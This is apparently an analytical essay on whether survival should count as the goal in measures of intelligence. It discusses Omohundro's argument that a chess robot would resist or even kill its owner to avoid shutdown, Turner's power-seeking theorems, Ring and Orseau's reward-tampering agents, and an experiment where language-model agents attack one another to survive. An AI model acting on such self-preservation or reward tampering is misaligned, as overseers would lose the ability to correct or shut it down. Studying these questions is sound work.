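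People also recognise intelligence in someone whose goal requires her own death. Suppose a ferry is sinking, and its engineer works out that the pumps will keep it afloat for forty minutes if somebody stays below to hold a broken valve open. She stays, knowing she will drown, and all the passengers get off. If the valve had been on the upper deck, the same reasoning would have saved her too, but it would be strange to call her more intelligent in that case. A test that scored survival would rank her below a colleague who understood nothing about the pumps and survived by running for the lifeboats.

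A defender of the survival view has two replies. One is that she served her kind, which Bruiger counts among an organism's purposes. But she might have stayed to save a cargo of rare manuscripts, and her reasoning about the pumps would have been just as good. The other reply is that she had the ability to survive and chose not to use it. This is a better answer, because abilities can go unused. But a tester who accepts it has to find out what she was trying to do before counting her death against her, and scoring agents by what they are trying to do is close to the view that the goal should stay open. (Legg and Hutter's formula can credit her only if her environment pays the reward before she drowns.)

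Legg and Hutter also give an example of an intelligent choice that kills the player, but this player can't foresee it. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player will be answering "Yes", but the man has secretly decided to shoot a player who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter think that "Yes" is still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows.

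Their formula gives the same result with plausible numbers. If each note is worth 0.05, a player who always says "Yes" earns 1 in the ordinary game, without the gun, and a player who says "No" only to the thirteenth note earns 0.95. In the game with the gun, the first player earns 0.6 before he dies and the second earns 0.95. If the rule about the gun adds ten bits to the program, the deadly game has 1/1,024 of the ordinary game's weight. The first player's 0.05 lead in the ordinary game therefore far outweighs his 0.35 deficit in the deadly one, which counts for only about 0.0003.

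### Learning new skills

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed another way to avoid a fixed goal. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after fifty games and the other after five million, the first counts as more intelligent. The tester chooses the range of tasks, which need not include survival.

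Universal intelligence also favours quick learners, because a slow one misses rewards while it learns. The two measures treat built-in knowledge differently. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that an agent can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes on Legg and Hutter's measure by memorising what AIXI would do for enough of the first steps, because later rewards count for very little. Chollet's measure would give such an agent almost no credit, since it has learned nothing. Legg and Hutter don't mind how an agent works inside, and they would accept even an absurdly large table of memorised answers if it let the agent succeed in a huge range of environments.

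Chollet's definition separates intelligence from survival even when survival is the task. A chick may crouch from its first day whenever a shadow passes over, and a young crow may learn to avoid a new kind of trap after one narrow escape. Both behaviours keep a bird alive, so a measure of survival would count both. On Chollet's definition, only the crow's behaviour is evidence of intelligence, because the chick didn't have to learn anything.

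Bennett traces Chollet's definition back to Legg and Hutter's. Both use Kolmogorov complexity and equate simplicity with generality. Bennett objects that they treat intelligence as a property of software alone. He writes an agent's success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the world, including whoever decides whether the behaviour succeeded. A steering program that works well in one car would crash another whose wheels turned the opposite way, although f₁ is the same in both. Bennett concludes that nobody can say how intelligent a program is without specifying its body and world.

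He thinks that Pei Wang's definition, adaptation with limited resources, can avoid this problem and still implies an ability to reach goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter had objected to the part of Wang's definition about resources. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would think it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

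In Bennett's own version, a system's body implies a set of goals, and the system's purpose is what it does. This is closer to Bruiger's view of where goals come from, but it doesn't make survival the goal, since a body does many things besides survive. Taken literally, it also makes some failures hard to describe. A moth that burns in a candle flame has done what moths do, so by this definition it hasn't failed at its purpose.

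### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Mathematicians usually consider this harmless because a program written for one machine can run on another with a translator added, so K can change by at most the translator's length. But K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a translator of only twenty bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In the example of A and B, a change of one bit was enough to reverse the ranking.

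Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Hutter was much more pessimistic in later work with Leike. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward for ever. They then choose the weights so that this environment has 0.999 of the total. Every agent that picks the right first action scores above 0.999, and every agent that always picks the wrong one scores below 0.001, however well they do in all the other environments.

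The same trick works with an environment that rewards only staying alive. If that environment has 0.999 of the weight, an agent's universal intelligence depends almost entirely on how well it survives. Bruiger could therefore get something close to a survival measure from Legg and Hutter's formula without changing it.

Leike and Hutter also show that a suitable machine can make any computable behaviour look intelligent. They take a fixed behaviour, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that seems normal until the agent departs from that behaviour, after which the rewards are zero for ever. If the machine gives this environment enough weight, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. If AIXI starts out with these weights, it will do nothing for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, because acting carries too great a risk of zero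 reward for ever. Under ordinary weights, that version of AIXI could score close to the minimum.

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they can't find a rule that picks out the natural ones. They report that Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, but found that his method had no solution. Another option is to admit only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Even then, the requirement might not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, the translators for their do-nothing machine needn't be long, because doing nothing has a very short description.

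Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, there is an environment that rewards what the first does and gives the second nothing from then on. Any ranking of agents across all computable environments therefore depends partly on how the environments are weighted.

This is a serious problem for Legg and Hutter's claim that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria". It is much less of a problem for the view that the goal should stay open, because a measure of survival also needs weights for different dangers, and nobody has found a natural set of those either. A tester can still choose a simple reference machine before looking at any agents and report the choice. The scores will be relative to that machine, but it is unlikely to have been chosen to favour one agent.

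### Who sets the goals

Another objection is that the goal is never really open, because somebody has to decide what earns a reward. Legg and Hutter can't leave this to the agent because, they say, a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards would always give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. A critic can therefore say that the measure rates agents on how well they obey other people's goals.

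Any single test has a particular goal, but the tester needn't have one in mind. Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could generate programs at random, run the agent in each resulting environment and weight the results by the programs' lengths. The tester might not know what an environment rewards until the agent is in it. The tester still influences the test through the reference machine and the sample of programs, but this is different from choosing a goal.

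The objection also applies to a survival test. Even if an animal sets its own goals, as Bruiger believes, the tester still chooses to score how long it lives rather than how well it eats or how many young it raises.

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that no goal could be general enough. They imagine a "universal goal" that covers all goals, as Legg and Hutter's weights cover all computable environments, and find it absurd because any actions that served some of the goals would work against others. That would be a good argument against an agent that pursued every goal at once, but Legg and Hutter's agent faces one environment at a time, with one standard of reward, and the tester adds up the results afterwards.

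### Agents that are still forming

Weinbaum and Veitas make the deeper criticism that the measure takes a finished agent for granted. The formula applies only once there is an agent with a definite boundary, abilities and a goal, and an environment outside that boundary. They argue that producing these things takes intelligence too, and that "general intelligence never starts with solving a problem but much earlier", when the problem itself takes shape. Their main example is evolution. Nobody gave it the problem of flight to solve, and the problem appears only when someone looks at a bird and asks what its wings are for.

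They call this process, in which boundaries, goals and abilities form together out of unplanned interactions, open-ended intelligence. They borrow the idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who held that we should understand an individual through the process that forms it, which is never quite complete. Their everyday example is an argument between two people. Neither knows where it will end, each may change the other's mind, and if they agree, they become a small system with a shared position that didn't exist before.

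Part of the criticism is wrong about what the standard definition excludes. Weinbaum and Veitas say it excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents, because nobody can work out such agents' responses in advance without knowing their goals. But an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so it can contain any opponent that a program could simulate. It can't contain AIXI, which no program can simulate, but that excludes much less than Weinbaum and Veitas claim.

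The point about forming problems is stronger. A scientist who notices a question nobody had thought to ask shows intelligence, and so, perhaps, does a woman who works out what to do with her life after her children leave home. Legg and Hutter's formula can account for the scientist, because in a complicated environment an agent often has to find the right smaller problems before it can earn any reward. It accounts less well for the woman, because she is still deciding what should count as success, and the formula applies only after that has been settled.

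But open-ended intelligence doesn't provide a rival measure. Weinbaum and Veitas describe it as "complementary" to the usual definition, and they concede that one can never speak of it clearly. They find some limited intelligence in galaxies, rivers and weather systems, since these too are individuals that take shape over time. Like Bruiger's definition, theirs applies to many things but gives little basis for ranking them, and they propose no way to compare the intelligence of two processes of formation.

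Their criticism does not favour a goal of survival either. An agent must already exist and have a boundary before it can try to survive, so a measure of an individual's survival assumes at least as much as Legg and Hutter's measure does. In Simondon's account, an individual may also change radically or break up as part of the process that formed it. If the two people in the argument parted as friends with nothing left to discuss, the small system they formed would end without having failed at anything.

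## The view that survival follows from other goals

Someone who leaves the goal open, as Legg and Hutter do, can still expect intelligent agents to protect themselves. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that capable systems will have a drive to protect themselves even if nobody builds one in. He starts with a robot that only plays chess. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them.

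The argument uses only expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results by the agent's own standard, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot values each win at 1 and expects 500 more wins if it stays on. Its owner is walking over to unplug it. Blocking the socket would take as much time as three wins and has a 50% chance of working, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 497, or about 248, compared with 0 for doing nothing. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that a robot which expects its owner to keep trying would have a reason to kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. The same reasoning would lead it to harden its body and keep spare copies of its data.

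Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this logic, although members of his audiences have stood up and screamed at him. The logic is simple, but it holds only if the robot cares about games it hasn't played yet and its own survival is the best way to get them. A robot that wants only to win the current game has no reason to protect itself afterwards, and one that wants good chess to exist, whoever plays it, might give up its power supply to a stronger program. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can act.

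Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Whether one of the chess robots promotes good chess by staying on, for instance, depends on the alternative. It does if the board would otherwise be empty, but it hinders good chess if a better player would otherwise take its place.

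### Counting goals

The claim that most goals lead to survival requires a way to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) supply one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, each carrying a reward. The agent's action determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. Turner and colleagues keep the layout of the world fixed, vary the rewards, and ask what an agent that chooses optimally would do.

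Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it dies. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in any of three rooms. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the place where it ends up matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four endings in 24 ways, and death gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent should go right, so it avoids death for three quarters of these goals, although survival is not part of any of them. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

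Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They prove that, for any set of rewards and any one ending in which the agent could remain, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the other endings as favour that one. If there are at least three such endings, then for some sets of rewards strictly more shufflings favour the others. A death state is only one ending, so agents of this kind tend to avoid it.

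"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state, roughly, as the average reward it could get from there across many different goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3. Staying alive is valuable in this model because it gives the agent more states to choose from.

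The result covers only optimal agents in finite worlds whose states they can fully observe, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. The conclusion about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about the long run. If the agent at the fork cared only about its next reward, it would compare the reward for death with the reward for the hall, and each would be higher equally often.

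Their example from the video game Pac-Man shows another limit. The player can die at once by going left, or go elsewhere and keep thousands of other endings within reach. Most shuffles favour going elsewhere. But some of those other endings are also deaths, because a player who dies later in another part of the maze reaches a different ending. The theorem therefore gives the player a reason not to die now, which is weaker than a reason to live as long as possible.

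Treating every shuffle as equally likely is also artificial. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Few designers would reward a robot most highly for being destroyed, but some might reward it for switching itself off after finishing its work. The share of real goals that favour survival depends on choices like these, so a theorem about shuffles cannot determine it.

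### Desires drawn at random

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that survival, money or technology would be useful to an agent that had them from the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow says a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

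To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a random number for how much Sia would like it. The draw favours no outcome, and each number is independent of the others. Gallow proves that in a single choice between any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. So if she can either save herself or let somebody destroy her, she is equally likely to prefer either.

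With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes averages many random numbers, so it is rarely very high or very low. The expected utility of an act with a definite outcome depends on fewer numbers, so it varies more and is more often the highest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three acts and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. This bias could work against survival, because a new and disruptive agent makes the future harder to foresee, so protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it.

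Gallow's even odds are consistent with the three-quarters chance at the fork. If Sia can choose her room after going right, she should go right unless death is the best of the four endings, which has a probability of 1/4. If a lottery will assign her room instead, she should compare death with the average of the three rooms, which is as likely to be worse than death as better, so her chance of going right falls to one half. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the control a living agent has over what happens next, and an agent that would have no such control has no general reason to prefer life.

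Gallow accepts part of this, since he also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He warns that this differs from a bias towards survival, although the two may coincide in a particular decision. In an online discussion of plans for seeking power, he describes two opposing biases. Sia is more likely to pick such a plan because there are more of them, but less likely to because each leaves more to chance. He does not know which bias would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

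Gallow also lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about, while Turner and colleagues attach rewards only to states. If Sia loves calculating the digits of π, she may resent any time she spends defending her computer. This is reasonable, since real agents have preferences about their own actions. But desires drawn at random are no more realistic than shuffled rewards. Gallow recognises that an agent trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task, but he sets the point aside. His argument still shows that "almost any goal" is too strong without further assumptions about the agent's situation.

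### An agent that controls its own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) approaches survival differently, by considering what would happen if highly intelligent agents could tamper with what they observe. Its agents are variants of AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser. Each has a "delusion box", a program that can change observations from the environment before they reach the agent. The agent writes this program itself. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

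They compare four kinds of agent, first with the box alone and then in a world that can also rewrite the agent's own code.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box | What it does when its code can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observations | Sets its reward to the maximum for ever | Acts as if its sole task were to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, the sooner the better | Shows itself observations that count as success | Finds a safe place to use the box, or pursues the goal in earnest |
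| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Tries to survive, but the box blinds it to danger |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids relying on it, since it hides the real world | Protects itself so that it can go on learning |

The reward-seeking agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

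Up to this point, nothing can harm the agent. Ring and Orseau now place its code inside the environment, where other things can alter it. They define a survival agent, which gets 1 point at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise, and ask when a reward-seeker would behave the same way.

Their argument covers a case with only two possible programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to give a reward of 0. The agent sets its reward to 1 while its original code is intact, and the reward falls to 0 once the simpleton replaces that code. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when it has survived, so the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for surviving. The agent must also keep receiving true information alongside its false reward, or it couldn't see threats coming.

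Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning, but the result depends on which program replaces the agent. If the new program also set the reward to 1, reward would no longer depend on keeping the original code, and the equivalence would fail.

Hutter thinks AIXI probably wouldn't tamper with its reward, because it would expect tampering to lead to an early death and little total reward. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-seeker, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and can still see the world. If so, it can collect its false reward and still look after itself.

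The agent protects itself without anyone telling it to, which supports the view that survival follows from other goals. The support is awkward, though, because by then the agent has given up whatever task the reward was supposed to encourage. For example, a chess program of this kind would guard its code skillfully but would no longer play chess.

Ring and Orseau also show that an agent that values only survival may stop learning. In their example, one action deletes the agent's program for a single step. Once the agent is sure enough of this, it never takes that action again. If the action later becomes harmless or even useful, the agent won't find out.

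### Selection among agents

Agents that protect themselves may also become common because the others disappear. Hutter imagines a virtual society in which agents compete for limited computing power. Those that aim to acquire it will usually get more of it and spread, while the others perish. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs seek computing power and use it to double in number every round, while the other 990 never multiply. After ten rounds, there are 10,240 of the first kind, more than 90% of the total even if none of the 990 has died.

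This argument doesn't require any agent to reason about its own survival, and it doesn't show that the agents that survive are more intelligent than those that don't. A simple program that copies itself quickly might displace a much more intelligent one that doesn't. Hutter says that the ability to survive and replicate is a key trait of intelligence in societies shaped by evolution, but that this ability isn't enough to define intelligence. He also describes worlds without this competition, such as one with a single inhabitant, where intelligence would need quite a different definition.

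Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that people wrongly attribute a desire to keep existing to all intelligent entities, when only those that evolve through selection have it. A designed system instead has a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world, and acts to maximize that number. Menezes argues that a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind would eventually do so by changing the rule.

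Menezes gives the example of a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid. The program's utility function rewards it for putting the tiles in order and subtracts a little for each move. If the program can also rewrite the function to give infinity for every arrangement, no solution to the puzzle can score higher, so the program rewrites the function and never moves another tile. Menezes adds that designers can't prevent this, because a superhuman intelligence can by definition find ways around any protection they think of.

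The weak step in Menezes's argument is the assumption that a program able to rewrite its function would want to. A program that wants the tiles in order will judge the change by its present function, which still counts a disordered grid as a failure. Similarly, a woman who wants her children to be safe wouldn't take a pill that made her indifferent to their safety. Omohundro therefore expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions. Gallow finds a bias in the same direction, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Menezes's argument works better for a program that wants its function to return a high number, whatever the function measures.

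Even that program might not become inert. If its goal is to keep the number high, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker does. It would do nothing only if reaching the high number once were enough. Menezes sees one way a designed system could become dangerous. Before it learns to alter its own utility function, it might start an evolutionary process whose products seek to persist. He concludes that protecting the function better increases this danger, because it gives the system more time to start such a process.

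### A hard goal that others could replace

Even if every intelligent being so far has had to survive, some other difficult task might have made the same demands. Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend this idea in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, replying to Damasio and the theory of autopoiesis. They argue that survival takes intelligence because it is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a constantly changing world, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could take its place.

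They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that all of these except prediction require grounding, which means that the agent's symbols must get their meaning from something outside the symbols. None of the four requires a body. They add that an algorithm which cares about nothing could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

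Their example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It can write programs, sell them, compare the returns from different kinds of work and drop the ones that pay badly. A human helper transfers the money and gives the model access to websites that block bots, but all the ideas must come from the model.

The example makes it plausible that demanding work needn't be about staying alive, but survival could still matter in it. Ma and Narayanan assume that the model has all the energy and computing power it needs, and nobody in the example tries to switch it off. If somebody did, Omohundro's argument would apply, because a model that isn't running earns nothing. Survival would then matter as a means of earning, but only until the deadline. A living animal has no such deadline, which is perhaps the clearest difference between needing to survive for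 a task and having survival as the task.

### Language models on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for survival behaviour in real programs. They put language models in charge of agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures competing for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gains 50 when it reaches an energy source. It dies if it runs out. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The agents' instructions contained these rules but no goal.

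In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Masumori and Ikegami recorded how often an agent attacked or shared, then repeated the trials with a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told each agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe route, while others had to cross poison and were warned that stepping on it would soon kill them.

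| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Followed the order, safe route | Followed the order, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
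| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, so each probably comes from only about six trials. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models have something like a survival instinct. They argue that human writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive, and that models pick up this reasoning when they are trained to predict the writing. This explanation differs from Omohundro's because a model that imitates people would protect itself even if survival served none of its goals.

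The results fit imitation better than instrumental reasoning. In the two-agent trials, the agents had no goal that survival would help them reach. Their status reports listed a parent, descendants and the number of steps they had survived, and they were instructed to describe their feelings, which encourages a model to play a living creature. Adding one sentence about a game cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that the attacks may reflect a genuine instinct rather than strategic play. But the sentence changed none of the rules, so an agent working out how to stay alive should have acted as before. A model continuing a familiar kind of story would naturally change its behaviour with the genre.

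The two experiments also give conflicting results about which models have the instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always followed the order to cross the poison, while GPT-4.1-mini never attacked but usually refused to cross. The stronger models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) always crossed, and the smaller models mostly refused. One would expect the opposite if self-protection came with general ability.

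It is hard to say whether crossing or refusing was the intelligent choice. The three models that always crossed got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, so the poison may well have killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that foresaw this would have gained nothing by obeying. But if an agent could have reached the treasure before dying, refusing meant putting survival above its only assigned goal.

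### Counting the same ability twice

Even if Omohundro is right that skilled agents usually protect themselves as a means to their goals, a measure of intelligence doesn't need separate points for survival. Those points would count the same ability twice, because a dead agent stops succeeding and a measure of success at other goals therefore already rewards survival wherever it helps. Hutter lists self-preservation among the traits that Legg and Hutter's definition includes implicitly.

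For example, suppose a cautious agent earns 0.6 points per step at some task and lasts all 100 steps, for a total of 60. A bolder agent earns 0.9 per step but dies after 70, for a total of 63. Its total already excludes the 27 points it missed by dying early, and it is still ahead. If the tester adds 0.2 points for each step alive, the cautious agent has 80 and the bold one has 77. The bonus reverses their ranking, although the tester has learned nothing new about how well either agent does the task.

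If survival rose with ability in every agent, extra points for survival would raise the scores without changing the ranking. The points can change the ranking only where a less successful agent survives better than a more successful one, and in those cases survival is a poor guide to success.

A defender could reply that testers often combine overlapping scores on purpose. The parts of an IQ test draw on much the same ability, and the total is more reliable than any one part because the parts' errors partly cancel out. Survival might be useful in this way when a tester can watch an agent only briefly at its real task. This is a fair reason to treat survival as evidence, but the tester would have to check that it improves predictions of success elsewhere, since an agent can also survive because it has a thick shell or because nothing attacked it. Survival would also be weaker evidence about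 agents whose goals don't require it.

The number of such agents depends on their goals and surroundings, as the fork with three rooms showed. They include the weaker AI that makes way for a stronger one, the model whose deadline has passed and the ferry engineer who stays below. A measure that assumes a goal of survival would rank all of them too low and some other agents too high. For example, it would score Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which is safe behind its delusion box but no longer does its job, above a robot that wore itself out bringing the milk.

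## What common definitions and tests assume

Someone who shares Bruiger's view might say that people who assess intelligence already assume a goal of survival but don't mention it. If so, a measure that presupposed survival would only make common practice explicit. Legg and Hutter similarly present their own definition, which leaves the goal open, as the common core of many others. Definitions and tests give evidence about both claims, because definitions show what people think they are assessing and tests show what earns a high score.

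### What 71 definitions mention

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter group definitions by source, quoting 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The sorting by content below and the resulting count are this report's own.

The definitions are sorted by their wording. A definition that mentions surviving or keeping a life going is counted under survival. One that doesn't, but mentions adapting or adjusting to surroundings or new situations, is counted under adaptation. One that mentions neither, but refers to goals, ends or purposes in general, is counted under goals. The rest are counted under abilities. Most of these list abilities such as reasoning, learning or memory, but a few fit badly, such as the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

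| What the definition mentions | Dictionaries and expert bodies | Psychologists | AI researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptation | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Goals in general | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Only abilities | 13 | 22 | 6 | 41 |
| Total | 18 | 35 | 18 | 71 |

Only one definition, by the American psychologist Anne Anastasi, uses the word "survival". The other definition in that row, by the British engineer Kevin Warwick, is "the mental ability to sustain successful life." A stricter reader might exclude it, since a successful life requires more than living a long time.

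Other cases are debatable too. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, describes intelligence as an ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment." The word "purposefully" puts his definition under goals, but dealing effectively with the environment sounds a lot like adaptation. Moving cases like his would change the middle rows but add nothing to survival.

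Legg and Hutter collected whatever definitions they came across, and they note that many dictionaries take their definitions from other dictionaries, so the proportions are only a rough guide to how people use the word. Still, if a goal of survival were part of the ordinary meaning of intelligence, more than two of the 71 definitions would probably mention it.

### Whether adaptation means survival

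Anastasi's definition comes from a 1992 article that explains psychological tests to counsellors. It refers to survival "within a particular culture", which needn't mean staying alive. For example, people might say that a clerk who can't use a computer can't survive in a modern office, meaning that he may lose his job. The definition also includes advancement, so it covers abilities that help someone who is already safe get promoted.

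The 16 definitions that mention adaptation could give Bruiger more support. One is by Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who devised the first practical intelligence test. He identifies intelligence with judgement, which he also calls the "faculty of adapting ones self to circumstances." For biologists, an adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. Researchers in Ashby's tradition also tie adaptive behaviour to staying alive. If all 16 definitions used the word in one of these ways, 18 of the 71, or roughly a quarter, would be about survival.

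Most definitions of intelligence that mention adaptation seem to mean something broader than survival. An immigrant who learns the language of her new country is adapting, though she might have lived just as long without it. People can also survive without adapting, as a tube-fed patient in a coma does. Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition counts finding a new environment as adapting, which includes leaving a dull job as well as fleeing a flood. The psychologist Dean Simonton writes of abilities that help people "adapt and thrive", and thriving is more than staying alive. Wang, an AI researcher, applies his definition to any information-processing system, including computer programs, which are not alive.

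The count also gives little support to Legg and Hutter's claim that success with respect to a goal is a common feature of these definitions. Only 15 of the 71 mention a goal of any kind, including the three that also mention adaptation. Ten of the 15 come from AI researchers, and none come from dictionaries or expert bodies.

Legg and Hutter could answer that a goal is often implicit. Many of the definitions mention solving problems, and nobody can solve a problem unless something counts as a solution. This answer works less well for Bruiger, who would have to say that a goal of survival is implicit too. To understand what it is to solve a crossword, we have to suppose that some entries are right and others wrong, but not that the solver wants to stay alive. So definitions of this kind assume a standard of success, but they leave open what the standard is.

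### Tests for people

If Boring was right that intelligence is whatever the tests measure, what earns a high score matters more than any definition. Binet and Théodore Simon published their first test in 1905 to predict which French schoolchildren would struggle in an ordinary classroom and need special teaching. Binet thought judgement was "of the utmost importance for practical life", but practical life for a schoolchild mostly meant lessons, and later a trade.

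In a typical item from one of Wechsler's tests, a person arranges red and white blocks to match a printed pattern. Copying the pattern doesn't make the person safer or healthier. Someone who does it well may want to please the tester, win a place at a school or go home early. The tester needs the person to try, but doesn't need to know which of these motives is behind the effort.

In a definition that Legg and Hutter quote, the British psychologist Cyril Burt says that testers try to rule out "the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry, and the like." This is difficult, because a bored child can get the same score as one who finds the task hard. IQ tests therefore assume that the person has the goal of answering correctly for as long as the test lasts.

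A few questions might concern danger, such as what to do on noticing smoke in a crowded theatre. A good answer describes something that could save lives, but the tester gives it points for the reasoning it shows, as with a good answer about how a piano and a drum are alike. Someone who would panic and run the wrong way in a real fire can still get full marks. To find out whether people with high scores live longer, researchers have to follow them for years.

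According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It arranges human mental abilities in three levels, with the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of statistical research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

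Survival doesn't appear in the theory, but this is limited evidence that a measure of intelligence should leave it out. The theory comes from a statistical sorting of the tasks psychologists chose to set, so it reflects what interested them, and none of those tasks put people's survival at stake.

### Tests for animals

Animals can't follow spoken instructions as people do, so testers often rely on hunger. An experimenter might underfeed a rat slightly, put food at the end of a maze and count its wrong turns on each run. Bruiger would point out that the food works as a reward because the rat has to eat to live.

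The score is still the number of wrong turns. A rat that goes straight to the food and leaves half of it scores better than one that takes several wrong turns and eats it all, although the second rat gets more nourishment. If a rat has just eaten and wanders around the maze, the tester will blame the test rather than conclude that the rat has become less intelligent. But ignoring food when full is sensible for an animal that aims to survive, so someone testing survival skills would have no reason to count it as a failure.

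The tester uses an animal's needs to motivate it but doesn't score how well the animal meets them. The reward doesn't even have to help the animal survive. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't nourish them.

### Tests for AI systems

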